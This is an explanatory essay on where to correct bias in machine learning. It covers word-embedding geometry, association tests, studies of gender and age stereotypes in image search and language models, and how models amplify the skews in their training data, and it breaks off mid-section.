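# Debiasing society or debiasing models: the dispute over where to correct bias in machine learning

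## Word embeddings, the meanings of "bias", and how the dispute began

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. When the examples are news articles, web pages, arrest files or loan records, the patterns include how a society treats women and men, or different ethnic groups. A model that learns from such material can link nursing with women, or certain first names with unpleasant words, even though no developer intended it. Researchers broadly agree that this happens but disagree about where to fix it. Some hold that the model only reflects society, so people who object to the bias should work on changing society. Others hold that developers should correct the model so that it does not reproduce the bias or make it stronger.

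The dispute took shape in 2016 around word embeddings, and much of the vocabulary both sides use still comes from that episode.

### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a list of numbers, called its vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word. The program roughly adds up a word's relationships to its neighbours everywhere the word occurs in a large body of text, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so they end up with similar numbers. The embedding at the centre of the dispute was learned from Google News articles and has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined it in *Man is to Computer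 Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* At the time, engineers were trying out embeddings as ready-made dictionaries for programs that search the web, parse CVs and sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

To measure how close two words are, researchers treat each vector as an arrow from a common starting point and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

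The numerator, the dot product, is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by the denominator, the product of the vectors' lengths, removes the effect of length, so only direction matters. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If each word had only two numbers, words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0.6.

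The difference between two word vectors can also capture how the words are related. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by arithmetic alone. The same arithmetic completes "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to" with "Japan", "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

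Now take the vector for "she" and subtract the vector for "he". The result is an arrow that points from "he" towards "she", and the dot product of any word w with that arrow shows which way the word leans, because

w · (she − he) = w · she − w · he

The score is how much closer the word lies to "she" than to "he". In the Google News embedding, the occupations that lean most towards "she" include "nurse", "homemaker", "receptionist" and "librarian". Those that lean most towards "he" include "captain", "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher". Bolukbasi and colleagues count the lean of "nurse" and "captain" as bias because neither word's definition mentions gender. They accept that "brother" leans towards "he", since being male is part of what the word means.

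A single pair of words gives a noisy measure of gender, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. They therefore took ten pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the one direction that best accounts for all ten differences. Across 327 occupation words, the absolute value of the cosine with this gender direction averaged 0.08, which they considered a substantial component. That average is modest, since two random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, but it doesn't show how strongly the most extreme words align with the gender direction.

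The geometry partly matches what people consider a stereotype. Ten American crowd workers rated each occupation, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the occupations' positions on the she–he line was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A second embedding, produced from general web text by a different method, put the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern is not specific to Google News. The program also generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and at least half the workers judged 29 of them stereotyped, including the pairing of "sewing" with "carpentry".

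A word embedding places "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he" because it draws on the wider context in which a word appears, not just the words directly beside it. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend not to state the gender readers expect, so a simple count of adjacent words would make nursing look like a man's job.

Current language models extend word embeddings by computing a new vector for each word based on the surrounding text, and subtraction still finds meaningful directions among these vectors. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) subtracted the average representation (the numbers inside the model) of novices' sentences from that of experts' sentences. In some small open models, a user's stated race changed the resulting expertise score, while the reading level of the answers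 barely changed. The old associations also persist. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) checked the gender lean of 124 concepts against a word embedding, then tested how the concepts affected nine models' guesses about a person's gender. The share of "female" guesses rose from 14.2% to 34.8% when the person merely encountered a female-associated concept, for example by walking past a cosmetics store.

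### What "bias" can mean

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what one means by "bias", which has several meanings in this field. The word entered English from the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve, as Ghosh and Wilson recount in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use a machine learning sense that is almost as neutral, in which "bias" is prior information of any kind, which an intelligent system needs. In this sense a bias is just a regularity that a program has found. For example, the embedding they tested places flower names nearer to pleasant words than it places insect names, an association nobody objects to.

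Anyone who objects to a regularity needs a standard that it departs from. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard and point out that the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. Their example is the American workforce of the time, in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the make-up of the population. Deciding whether either also deviates from a moral standard takes further facts and a view about how jobs ought to be distributed. The chosen standard is usually called the baseline.

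People in this dispute mostly measure bias against one of two baselines. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, separate statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data or model and the facts it is meant to describe. For example, a bank that wants to predict repayment can learn only from the loans it granted, because the people it turned away never had the chance to repay. Its records may also miss the informal lending that immigrant communities have often relied on, and so understate how reliably those borrowers repay their debts. Better sampling and measurement would, in principle, reduce these errors.

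Societal bias is objectionable inequality or prejudice in the world, and better measurement does not remove it. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would be free of statistical bias but would still reflect any injustice behind the crime rates, including in what a society chooses to define as a crime. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) concludes that an algorithm can reproduce an injustice accurately and thereby reinforce it. In practice, the two kinds of bias often occur together. For example, arrest records misstate who commits crimes, and where the police target one group, this error results from societal bias.

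Caliskan-Islam and colleagues add a narrower term in their 2016 draft, reserving "prejudice" for harmful bias. They argue that it can be identified only by its consequences, because no calculation on the vectors alone can tell a harmful regularity from a harmless one. In the version published in *Science* the following year, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan instead call the harmful associations "stereotyped" and use "prejudiced" for the actions people or systems take because of them. Under this definition, an embedding that nobody uses cannot be prejudiced, even if it places "nurse" much closer to "she" than to "he".

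The nurse example shows how the senses of "bias" differ. The word "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", which is a regularity. This is a statistical bias only if it misstates the facts, and most nurses are in fact women. It records a societal bias if unfair pressures steer women into nursing and men away from it. If a hiring program marks down applicants for a nursing post because they are men, that is prejudice in the 2017 sense.

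Much of the research does not distinguish these meanings. For *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language technology and found the same term used for quite different things. Researchers had used "racial bias" for an embedding that places African American names near unpleasant words, and also for a filter that scores tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first concerns how text depicts people, and the second concerns how a system treats the people who write it. Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of 189 papers gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. The omission matters because a judgment of bias "presupposes a normative baseline" (*Justice After Identity*, 2026), so a paper that does not state its baseline still relies on one.

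### Harm from decisions and harm from portrayal

Blodgett and colleagues want authors to state who a biased system harms, and how. They sort these harms using a distinction that Solon Barocas and others had introduced in 2017. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or housing unfairly between social groups. A system that shows a group in a worse light, demeans it or leaves it out causes representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. The search itself doesn't deny anyone a job, but the worry is that millions of such results affect people's beliefs about who can be a doctor, and so the standing of women.

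Machine translation provides an example of portrayal. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation of "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." into Hungarian, whose pronouns have no gender, and back into English. The nurse became female and the doctor male. The original sentences specified both genders, so the result is an error as well as a stereotype.

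A word embedding can affect a hiring or lending decision only through another program, and how much of its bias carries over to the decision is an empirical question. Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers seldom investigated it. Of the 146 papers they reviewed, 30 cited harm from decisions as a motive for the work, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Work on embeddings was especially likely to be justified by downstream effects that the researchers had not measured. Blodgett and colleagues quote the 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues as one example, and recommend treating harm from portrayal as serious in its own right, so that the case against a stereotyped system does not depend on hypothetical harm from a use such as résumé screening.

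### The 2016 paper

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who worked at Boston University and Microsoft Research, began by complaining that none of the hundreds or thousands of papers on word embeddings had recognised "how blatantly sexist the embeddings are". They credited one independent forerunner, a 2015 blog post by B. Schmidt that proposed removing gender from an embedding altogether. To show why the sexism mattered, they described a hypothetical search engine.

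Suppose a user searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's directory has 127 pages for such students, which differ only in the students' names. An embedding can improve the search because it places "graduate research assistant", the phrase on the pages, close to "PhD student", the phrase in the query. But it also places computing terms closer to men's names than to women's. If two pages differed only in the names "John" and "Mary", the embedding would rank John's page higher. This would make women computer scientists harder to find and widen the gap between men and women in the field.

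The paper presents the example as hypothetical and reports no test of a search engine. Nothing relevant in the pages favors either student, so even a tiny difference in the vectors can decide who ranks higher, and can do so the same way in every search. A weak statistical tendency in the news then becomes a fixed ranking of people. The paper uses the example to illustrate amplification, in which a model's output shows a stronger association between a group and a trait than its training data does.

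Most of the paper presents an algorithm for debiasing, which means weakening the associations between social groups and other traits. The algorithm does this by removing the gender direction from words like "nurse". Only the closing discussion considers whether the whole project might be misplaced. It describes the view that bias in an embedding merely reflects bias in society, so one should try to "debias society rather than word embeddings". The paper names nobody who held this view and answers it in a few sentences.

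They first reply that computer systems rely more and more on embeddings, so they hope that less biased embeddings may "in a small way" help to reduce gender bias in society. They hedge this claim and offer no evidence for it. Their second, more modest reply is that machine learning should at least not inadvertently amplify the biases it learns. This is much harder to reject, since few people who want a fairer society would want machines to make it less fair in the meantime. But it depends on amplification actually occurring, and for search engines the paper's only support was the story of John and Mary.

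Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" may be a useful statistic, and that some applications might do better with the original embedding. Given the risk of amplifying stereotypes, they still recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use the debiased version as far as possible. This recommendation assumes that amplifying stereotypes is worse than losing accuracy, and a reader who cares more about accuracy could disagree.

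The dispute has since spread well beyond embeddings. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of methods for finding unfair behaviour in software, reports that some critics see limited value in repairing algorithms until society has dealt with the problems that shape how people choose and use them. The survey answers that both should go on together, with technical repair as the short-term work and social reform as the long-term work. The hope expressed in 2016 was similar but did not divide the work this way.

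### The two arguments, premise by premise

Neither side usually sets its case out in steps. The mirror argument, that a model's bias merely reflects society's and so the model is the wrong thing to correct, needs four premises:

1. The bias is in society.
2. The model reproduces it faithfully.
3. Fault lies where the bias originates.
4. The remedy belongs where the fault lies.

It follows that people should correct society and not the model.

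The correction argument also needs four:

1. Models amplify or entrench social bias.
2. Correction works, at an acceptable cost.
3. There is a defensible standard to correct towards.
4. Correction prevents harm or improves society.

It follows that developers should correct their models.

The mirror argument protects a model only to the extent that the model is accurate. If a model exaggerates a bias it learned, the excess did not originate in society. Anyone who holds that fault lies where a bias originates must then assign that part of the fault to the model and its developers, and accept a remedy there. "Accurate" is also ambiguous, because a model can describe its training text correctly and still be wrong about the world. For example, a program that copied the frequency of "male nurse" in newspapers would match newspaper usage but misstate the share of hospital nurses who are men.

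The correction argument can hold even if a model reproduces society's biases without exaggerating them, because its first premise covers entrenching bias as well as amplifying it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues describe how entrenchment could happen. Companies often switch off a system's learning once the product is in use, so its associations stay fixed while society changes, and people may no longer routinely re-examine the procedure. If such a model does damage, the dispute is over whether the bias has to be treated at its origin. Many problems can be treated elsewhere, as when a town whose river carries lead from a mine upstream blames the mine and still filters its own tap water. Defenders of the mirror argument have to explain why models are different, perhaps because debiasing them does not work or because it draws attention away from the bias in society.

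Some cases also make the argument for correction look easier than it is. It is obvious that two pages that differ only in a name, John or Mary, should rank equally. But people disagree about how many women should appear in an image search for "captain". Some defend the present share, some half, and some a figure in between, and a developer who corrects the results has to pick one.

A middle position is to leave the representation unchanged and govern what the system does. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues summarized this position in 2016 as "awareness is better than blindness", and doubted that altering an embedding was the right remedy. They accept the mirror argument's main factual claim, that language carries a society's biases into any system that learns from it, but reject its conclusion because they still want developers to stop the system from acting on those biases. The 2017 version in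 *Science* recommends "the explicit characterization of acceptable behavior". For a program that screens résumés, that could mean leaving the word vectors unchanged, but writing down and enforcing what counts as non-discrimination when the program decides whom to put forward.

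## Mirroring: how accurately models reflect society

The mirror argument starts from the factual premises that the bias is in society and that the model reproduces it faithfully. Both are hard to test unless "society" is defined, because a model could match at least three different things: facts about the world, such as the share of nurses who are women; people's beliefs, such as what they would guess that share to be; or what people write and photograph.

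Suppose that in some country 88% of nurses are women, the public estimates 95%, and 99 of the first 100 faces in an image search for "nurse" are female. Suppose too that newspapers there print "male nurse" three times as often as "female nurse". A program that copied public opinion would overstate the share of women by 7 percentage points, and one that copied the image search by 11. A program that estimated the share from the newspaper phrases would put it at 25%.

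### The Word Embedding Association Test

To find out whether word embeddings carry people's associations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted a method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing keys as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of how closely the ideas are linked in the mind. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines in place of reaction times. It scores a word w against two lists of attribute words, for example pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B):

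s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares two lists of target words, such as flowers (X) and insects (Y), and expresses the gap between them as an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In a small example with invented numbers, "love" is the only pleasant word and "filth" the only unpleasant one. If "rose" has a cosine of 0.5 with "love" and 0.2 with "filth", its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose "daisy" scores 0.1, "wasp" −0.1 and "flea" −0.3. The flowers then average 0.2 and the insects −0.2, a gap of 0.4. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.22, so the effect size d is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the test divides the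 same words into two equal lists in every possible way. Only one of the six possible divisions gives a gap as large as 0.4, so the probability of getting it by chance is one in six. That is weak evidence, and real tests use longer lists. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, the effect size was 1.50, and the probability of getting it by chance was below one in ten million.

These tests used an embedding built from a web crawl of 840 billion words. European American names lay closer to pleasant words than African American names did (d = 1.41). Men's names lay closer to career words, and women's names to family words (d = 1.81). Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report finding every bias from the psychological literature that they looked for. They also tested the names from a field experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only the applicant's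 name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, those names were again closer to pleasant words than the African American names were (d = 1.50).

These results are about attitudes. No fact makes "Brad" a more pleasant name than "Jamal", so the embedding can't be factually right or wrong about it. The results also can't show whether an embedding exaggerates an attitude. The link between women and family had an effect size of 0.72 in people and 1.81 in the embedding, but the first figure reflects variation among test-takers and the second reflects variation among words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the two numerically.

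### Job statistics and a century of text

The same team also compared embeddings with official statistics on gender. They computed how much more strongly 50 occupation words were associated with words such as "she" and "daughter" than with "he" and "son", then compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census was 0.84. The team had to make some compromises, such as shortening "chemical engineer" to "engineer" because the embedding had vectors only for single words.

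A correlation of 0.90 strongly supports the mirror argument, but it doesn't show whether the model's estimates are the right size. If women hold 20%, 50% and 80% of the posts in three jobs, a model that put the shares at 5%, 50% and 95% would exaggerate the differences, and one that put them at 10%, 40% and 70% would understate women's share of every job. Both would have a correlation of 1 with the true shares, because correlation ignores any uniform stretch or shift.

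Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, measured how strongly the Google News embedding associated occupations with women or men. The share of women in an occupation accounted for about half the variation in this association (r² = 0.499). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women had almost no lean towards either gender, so this embedding showed little sign of a general tilt towards men.

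Garg and colleagues examined word embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, learned from American books and other historical text. As women entered more occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the gender association of occupation words moved, on average, towards neutral at a similar pace. But in every decade, even the words for occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to words for men, which employment figures can't explain. Garg and colleagues also point out that text from 1910 may not represent popular attitudes of the time, since only some people's writing reached print.

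Embeddings also matched the workforce much less closely for ethnicity than for gender. In the Google News embedding, how strongly an occupation leaned towards Hispanic surnames accounted for 28% of the variation in Hispanic workers' relative share of that occupation. For Asian surnames and workers, the figure was under 7%. "Professor", "physicist" and "scientist" were among the occupations closest to Asian surnames, which Garg and colleagues link to the stereotype of Asian Americans as a "model minority".

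### Beliefs fit better than headcounts

An embedding that departs from the employment figures may reflect what people believe, and the historical embeddings do change with attitudes. The gender associations of adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920, but was outside the top hundred by 1990. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "inhibited" and "passive" in 1990. Psychologists surveyed Princeton undergraduates on their stereotypes of Chinese people in 1933 and 1969. Changes in the students' answers accounted for 47% of the variation in how the same words' associations changed in the embeddings.

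To measure present-day stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected crowd ratings of occupations, which had a correlation of 0.51 with the embedding. The team also asked crowd workers to name words they associated with stereotypes of men or women, such as "football" and "sewing". Of the 100 most common suggestions, 89% lay closer to the pronoun that matched the stereotype.

Garg and colleagues used the crowd's occupation ratings to separate people's beliefs about jobs from who actually works in them. On their list of occupations, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding's lean, and the actual share of women accounted for 45%. They then predicted each occupation's lean from its share of women. The error in each prediction shows how much more feminine or masculine the word's lean is than expected from the workforce. They did the same for the crowd ratings, and the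 two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.81. Where the crowd thought of a job as more feminine than its workforce was, the embedding usually leaned the same way.

A draft of the article (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) included both the crowd's ratings and the share of women in a single regression. The ratings remained a strong predictor, and the share of women added no detectable predictive power. The corresponding part of the published version omits this regression, so I would give it little weight.

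Crowd workers may not represent the American public, and the embeddings could match the workforce less closely because the news articles are older than the 2015 employment figures. Even so, the evidence suggests that embeddings reflect what people think about jobs more closely than who holds them.

### What people leave unwritten, and who does the writing

Text records the world unevenly because people seldom state what everyone already knows. The philosopher Paul Grice described this habit as a rule of conversation, that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) uses this rule to explain why writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so the ordinary colour appears less often than it should in the text a program learns from. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*,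 questioned the assumption that people write about things as often as they happen. In one of their examples, repeated in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

Reporting bias explains why "male nurse" appears more often in print than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" many times more often than "male quarterback". Language models, like word embeddings, partly overcome it. Earlier work had repeatedly found that small models made reporting bias worse, but Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects and found that they could overcome some forms of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models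 correctly rated impossible events, which hardly ever appear in text, as improbable. They had more difficulty telling unlikely events from likely ones, because unlikely events get plenty of coverage. These 2022 results concern colours and everyday events, and they don't settle how well a larger model estimates who does which job.

How accurately a model reflects society also depends on whose writing it learns from. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concede that web text is "not representative of any one population" and suspect that theirs was disproportionately American. Ferrer, Such and Criado (2019), in *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics*, note that the news articles used to train word embeddings come from a particular country and culture. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the association test to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 languages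 from a web crawl, and found stronger gender stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries. An English embedding therefore doesn't represent society in general, and even for one country it gives most weight to the people who publish most.

### Why analogies exaggerate

The analogies that made word embeddings notorious, such as the one pairing "computer programmer" with "homemaker", are weaker evidence than the association tests. Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their analogies for "she" and "he" by scoring pairs of words x and y:

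score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), provided x and y are close together

If x and y are the same word, x − y is zero and has no direction, so the formula can't give a score. It therefore can't produce "he is to doctor as she is to doctor", even if "doctor" is equally associated with both sexes. Standard programs for puzzles such as "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" have a similar restriction, because they exclude any word that appears in the question. They must return a word other than "doctor", and the nearest one may be "nurse".

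The formula also doesn't account for the size of the difference between x and y. Two near-synonyms whose vectors differ only slightly can score as high as a pair whose vectors differ a lot, as long as the difference points in the right direction. Crowd workers judged only the 150 top-scoring pairs out of a vast number, so the 29 they considered stereotyped can't be used to estimate how common stereotypes are in the embedding as a whole. The Word Embedding Association Test avoids the problem with identical words, because a word equally close to both lists scores zero.

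### Faces in image search

Distances between vectors have no natural unit, so they are a poor way to tell whether a source exaggerates. Counting faces is more direct. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) chose 3,495 English terms for kinds of people, including occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 they downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each term, and three people judged the gender of every face. The researchers scored each term from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all male), with 0 for an even split. For text, they rescaled the Google News embedding so that the most female term scored −1 and the most male term 1.

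Across the 2,986 terms scored in both images and text, images showed a stronger gender lean than text for both female-leaning and male-leaning terms. The average male lean was 0.14 in images and 0.03 in text. A separate group of 2,500 people said which gender they would expect for each term. Compared with their answers, images overstated the male lean by 0.025 and text understated it by 0.084.

The team could match 685 occupations with 2019 US employment figures. The workforce score averaged 0.08, which means the average occupation was 54% men. The Google Images score was higher, at 0.15, or about 57.5% men. The text score was 0, which is less male than the workforce.

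The result for text deserves some caution, because the most extreme terms set the ends of the scale and a score of 0 need not mean an even split, though Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results with other ways of rescaling. Garg and colleagues found more stereotyping in the same embedding than the workforce could explain, but this does not necessarily contradict the result, because the two teams measured different things. If "nurse" leans too far towards women and "mechanic" too far towards men, the errors cancel in an average over all occupations but still show up when each occupation is compared with its own workforce.

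The team then tested whether the pictures affect people who see them. In an experiment with 423 Americans, one group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each, another searched Google News for them and uploaded descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation. Ratings in the image group were more strongly gendered than in either other group, by 0.06 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum. The text and control groups did not differ detectably. For "model", the average rating was −0.32 after reading text and −0.62 after looking at images.

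An effect of 0.06 is small, and people gave the ratings immediately after handling a picture. The effect may last longer, since on an Implicit Association Test three days later, only the image group showed a stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues treat that result as suggestive because scores on this test were less stable across their studies. If the effect lasts, pictures help form the beliefs they appear to reflect, and it is harder to argue that the bias begins in society and only then passes into the media.

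### Age in pictures, language models and résumés

Models can misrepresent age as well as gender shares. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, chose age because it has a definite true value. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men, and no correlation over the past decade between the share of women in an occupation and its median age, so a model that accurately reflected the workforce would show neither pattern.

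A study of nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube found that women appeared younger than men across these sources. Some of this gap reflects who becomes famous. Among celebrities whose birth dates and photograph dates are public, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 5.35 years younger in Google Images. These are real ages, so the photographs are accurate about the people in them but misleading as a guide to women and men in general.

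For ordinary occupations the comparison is coarser, because the census gives age by gender only for five broad industries. Google Images correlated only weakly with those figures (0.13). In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year the team checked, but in the images men were older.

The same association appears in language models. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, terms more associated with men were also more associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 3,495 terms. Eight other models, including GPT-4, gave similar results. The models' associations helped predict real ages in the census, so they contain some accurate information, but the workforce shows no such correlation. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because many of the terms are not occupations and age words such as "senior" also refer to rank. The pattern held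 when the team used other words to define age.

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They gave it women's and men's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. For the same occupation, the model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The résumés can be compared directly with the workforce, which has no such age gap, so in this case the model exaggerated the difference between women and men.

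ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women. Over 30 years that adds up to 1.2 points, which would matter mainly when applicants are nearly tied. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. These numbers come from a model that has since been superseded. Later models still carry gender associations, as the 2026 experiments by Chen, West and Gonen show, but those experiments measured how concepts shift a model's predictions about gender, not whether the predictions match the workforce.

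In a second experiment on viewers, 459 Americans were randomly assigned to search for pictures of occupations or for unrelated pictures. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman then estimated the average age in that occupation at 1.75 years below the control group's estimate, while those who uploaded a picture of a man estimated it at 0.64 years above. Because participants chose their own pictures, some of the difference may reflect what they already believed. The team therefore compared them with control participants who already thought of the occupation as mostly female or mostly male, and found that the pictures still widened the age gap by 0.84 years. Control participants also preferred older hires for occupations they associated with men.

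### Which mirror is left

The first premise of the mirror argument is well supported. The stereotypes in embeddings also appear in surveys, reaction times and employers' responses to résumés, none of which depend on a machine learning model. The second premise is true only in a limited form. Models closely reproduce widely shared associations, and word embeddings rank occupations by their share of women fairly well. They are much less reliable about the size of a difference, and they show an age pattern that does not exist in the workforce.

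A defender of the mirror argument can therefore say that models reflect what people think and publish, but not that they simply reflect the facts. This makes it harder to blame society alone. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) develops a method for tracing an embedding's bias back to its training text, which someone chose. A developer who trains a model on news articles and celebrity photographs did not create the stereotypes in those sources, but did decide to use the sources as a description of the world.

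## Amplification: how a model can strengthen the bias it learned

A model could end up more skewed than its sources even if the developer chose perfectly representative ones. This amplification counts against the argument that models only mirror their data.

Measuring amplification takes two numbers, one from the training data and one from the output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used photographs with labels for the activity and for the gender of the person doing it. For cooking, the first number was

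b = (cooking photographs showing a woman) / (cooking photographs showing a woman or a man)

which came to 67% in the training data. They then trained a model to label photographs and ran it on new ones, which they assumed had the same mix. Women made up 84% of the people it labelled as cooking, so the amplification was 17 percentage points. For an overall figure they averaged this difference across activities, each time using the gender that already had the majority.

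The average amplification over 212 activities was 5 points, but some activities showed far more. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training photographs but 12% in the model's labels, and the share of men among people tuning rose from 88% to 100%. Activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% had an average amplification of 7.2 points. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, so a model can amplify some associations while weakening others. In a second test, on 66 kinds of object that appear alongside people, the average amplification was 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed some.

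### Choosing the likeliest answer

A program can amplify a bias just by maximising its accuracy. Suppose two thirds of photographed cooks are women, and a picture gives no other clue to the cook's gender. A program that always answers "woman" is right two thirds of the time. A program that answers "woman" for a random two thirds of such pictures and "man" for the rest reproduces the true share, but it is right only

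(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

of the time, or about 56%. Training for accuracy therefore favours the program that always says "woman", and 67% in the data becomes 100% in the output. The same holds for any majority share p between one half and one: always choosing the majority beats matching the true share by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive.

Most photographs do contain clues, which limit the effect. If the program could recognise the cook's gender in half the pictures and answered "woman" in the other half, its output would be about 83% women. The model that Zhao and colleagues tested often had to guess, since it correctly identified both the activity and the person or object in a given role only about 24% of the time. Such models fill gaps with whatever usually appears with the rest of the scene. This makes "spatula" a sensible guess for a blurry utensil in a picture of someone cooking, but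 it also leads the model to label a blurry cook "woman".

Machine translation can amplify bias when it has to choose a gendered pronoun. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Of the 50 occupation words they tried, most got "he" and about a quarter got "she". The gender lean of each word's vector almost perfectly predicted the pronoun. Because the translator has to print a single pronoun, an occupation that leans slightly towards men gets "he" every time, just like one that leans heavily. A translator that offered both pronouns would avoid this amplification.

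Image generators don't have to pick the likeliest picture. Many of them start from random noise and remove it step by step, which gives a different picture each time, and the user or deployer can change how they do it. One setting, the guidance scale w, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step the program computes one direction for pictures that fit the prompt and another for pictures in general, and combines them:

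guided = prompted + w × (prompted − general)

When w is zero, the program follows what it learned about pictures that fit the prompt. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes those pictures from others. If pictures of lawyers differ from other pictures partly in showing more men, a larger w can exaggerate that difference too.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested such settings on models trained with deliberately skewed data, including a collection of faces in which 95% of the young people were female and 95% of the old people were male. The same trained model produced output less skewed than its training data with low guidance and few steps, and more skewed with high guidance. They also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used generator, for "a portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of pictures that fitted the gender stereotype went from 94.9% to 98.7%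 depending on the number of steps, and it kept rising after picture quality had levelled off. Roos and colleagues did not estimate the gender balance of lawyers in the generator's training data, so this result shows that the number of steps changes the bias, but not whether the output is more biased than the data. Even so, the bias in a model's output depends partly on whoever chooses the guidance scale, and not only on society.

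### Unequal error rates

A model can also amplify an imbalance by making more mistakes about the smaller group. Suppose 100 people are qualified for a job, 20 women and 80 men, and a program finds 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 12 women and 64 men, so women are 12/76, or 15.8%, of those found. In general, the program multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of the two hit rates:

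(women found / men found) = (women / men) × (women's hit rate / men's hit rate)

Here the ratio of women to men is 20/80 × 60/80 = 0.1875, or three women for every sixteen men. Whenever the smaller group has the lower hit rate, its share shrinks.

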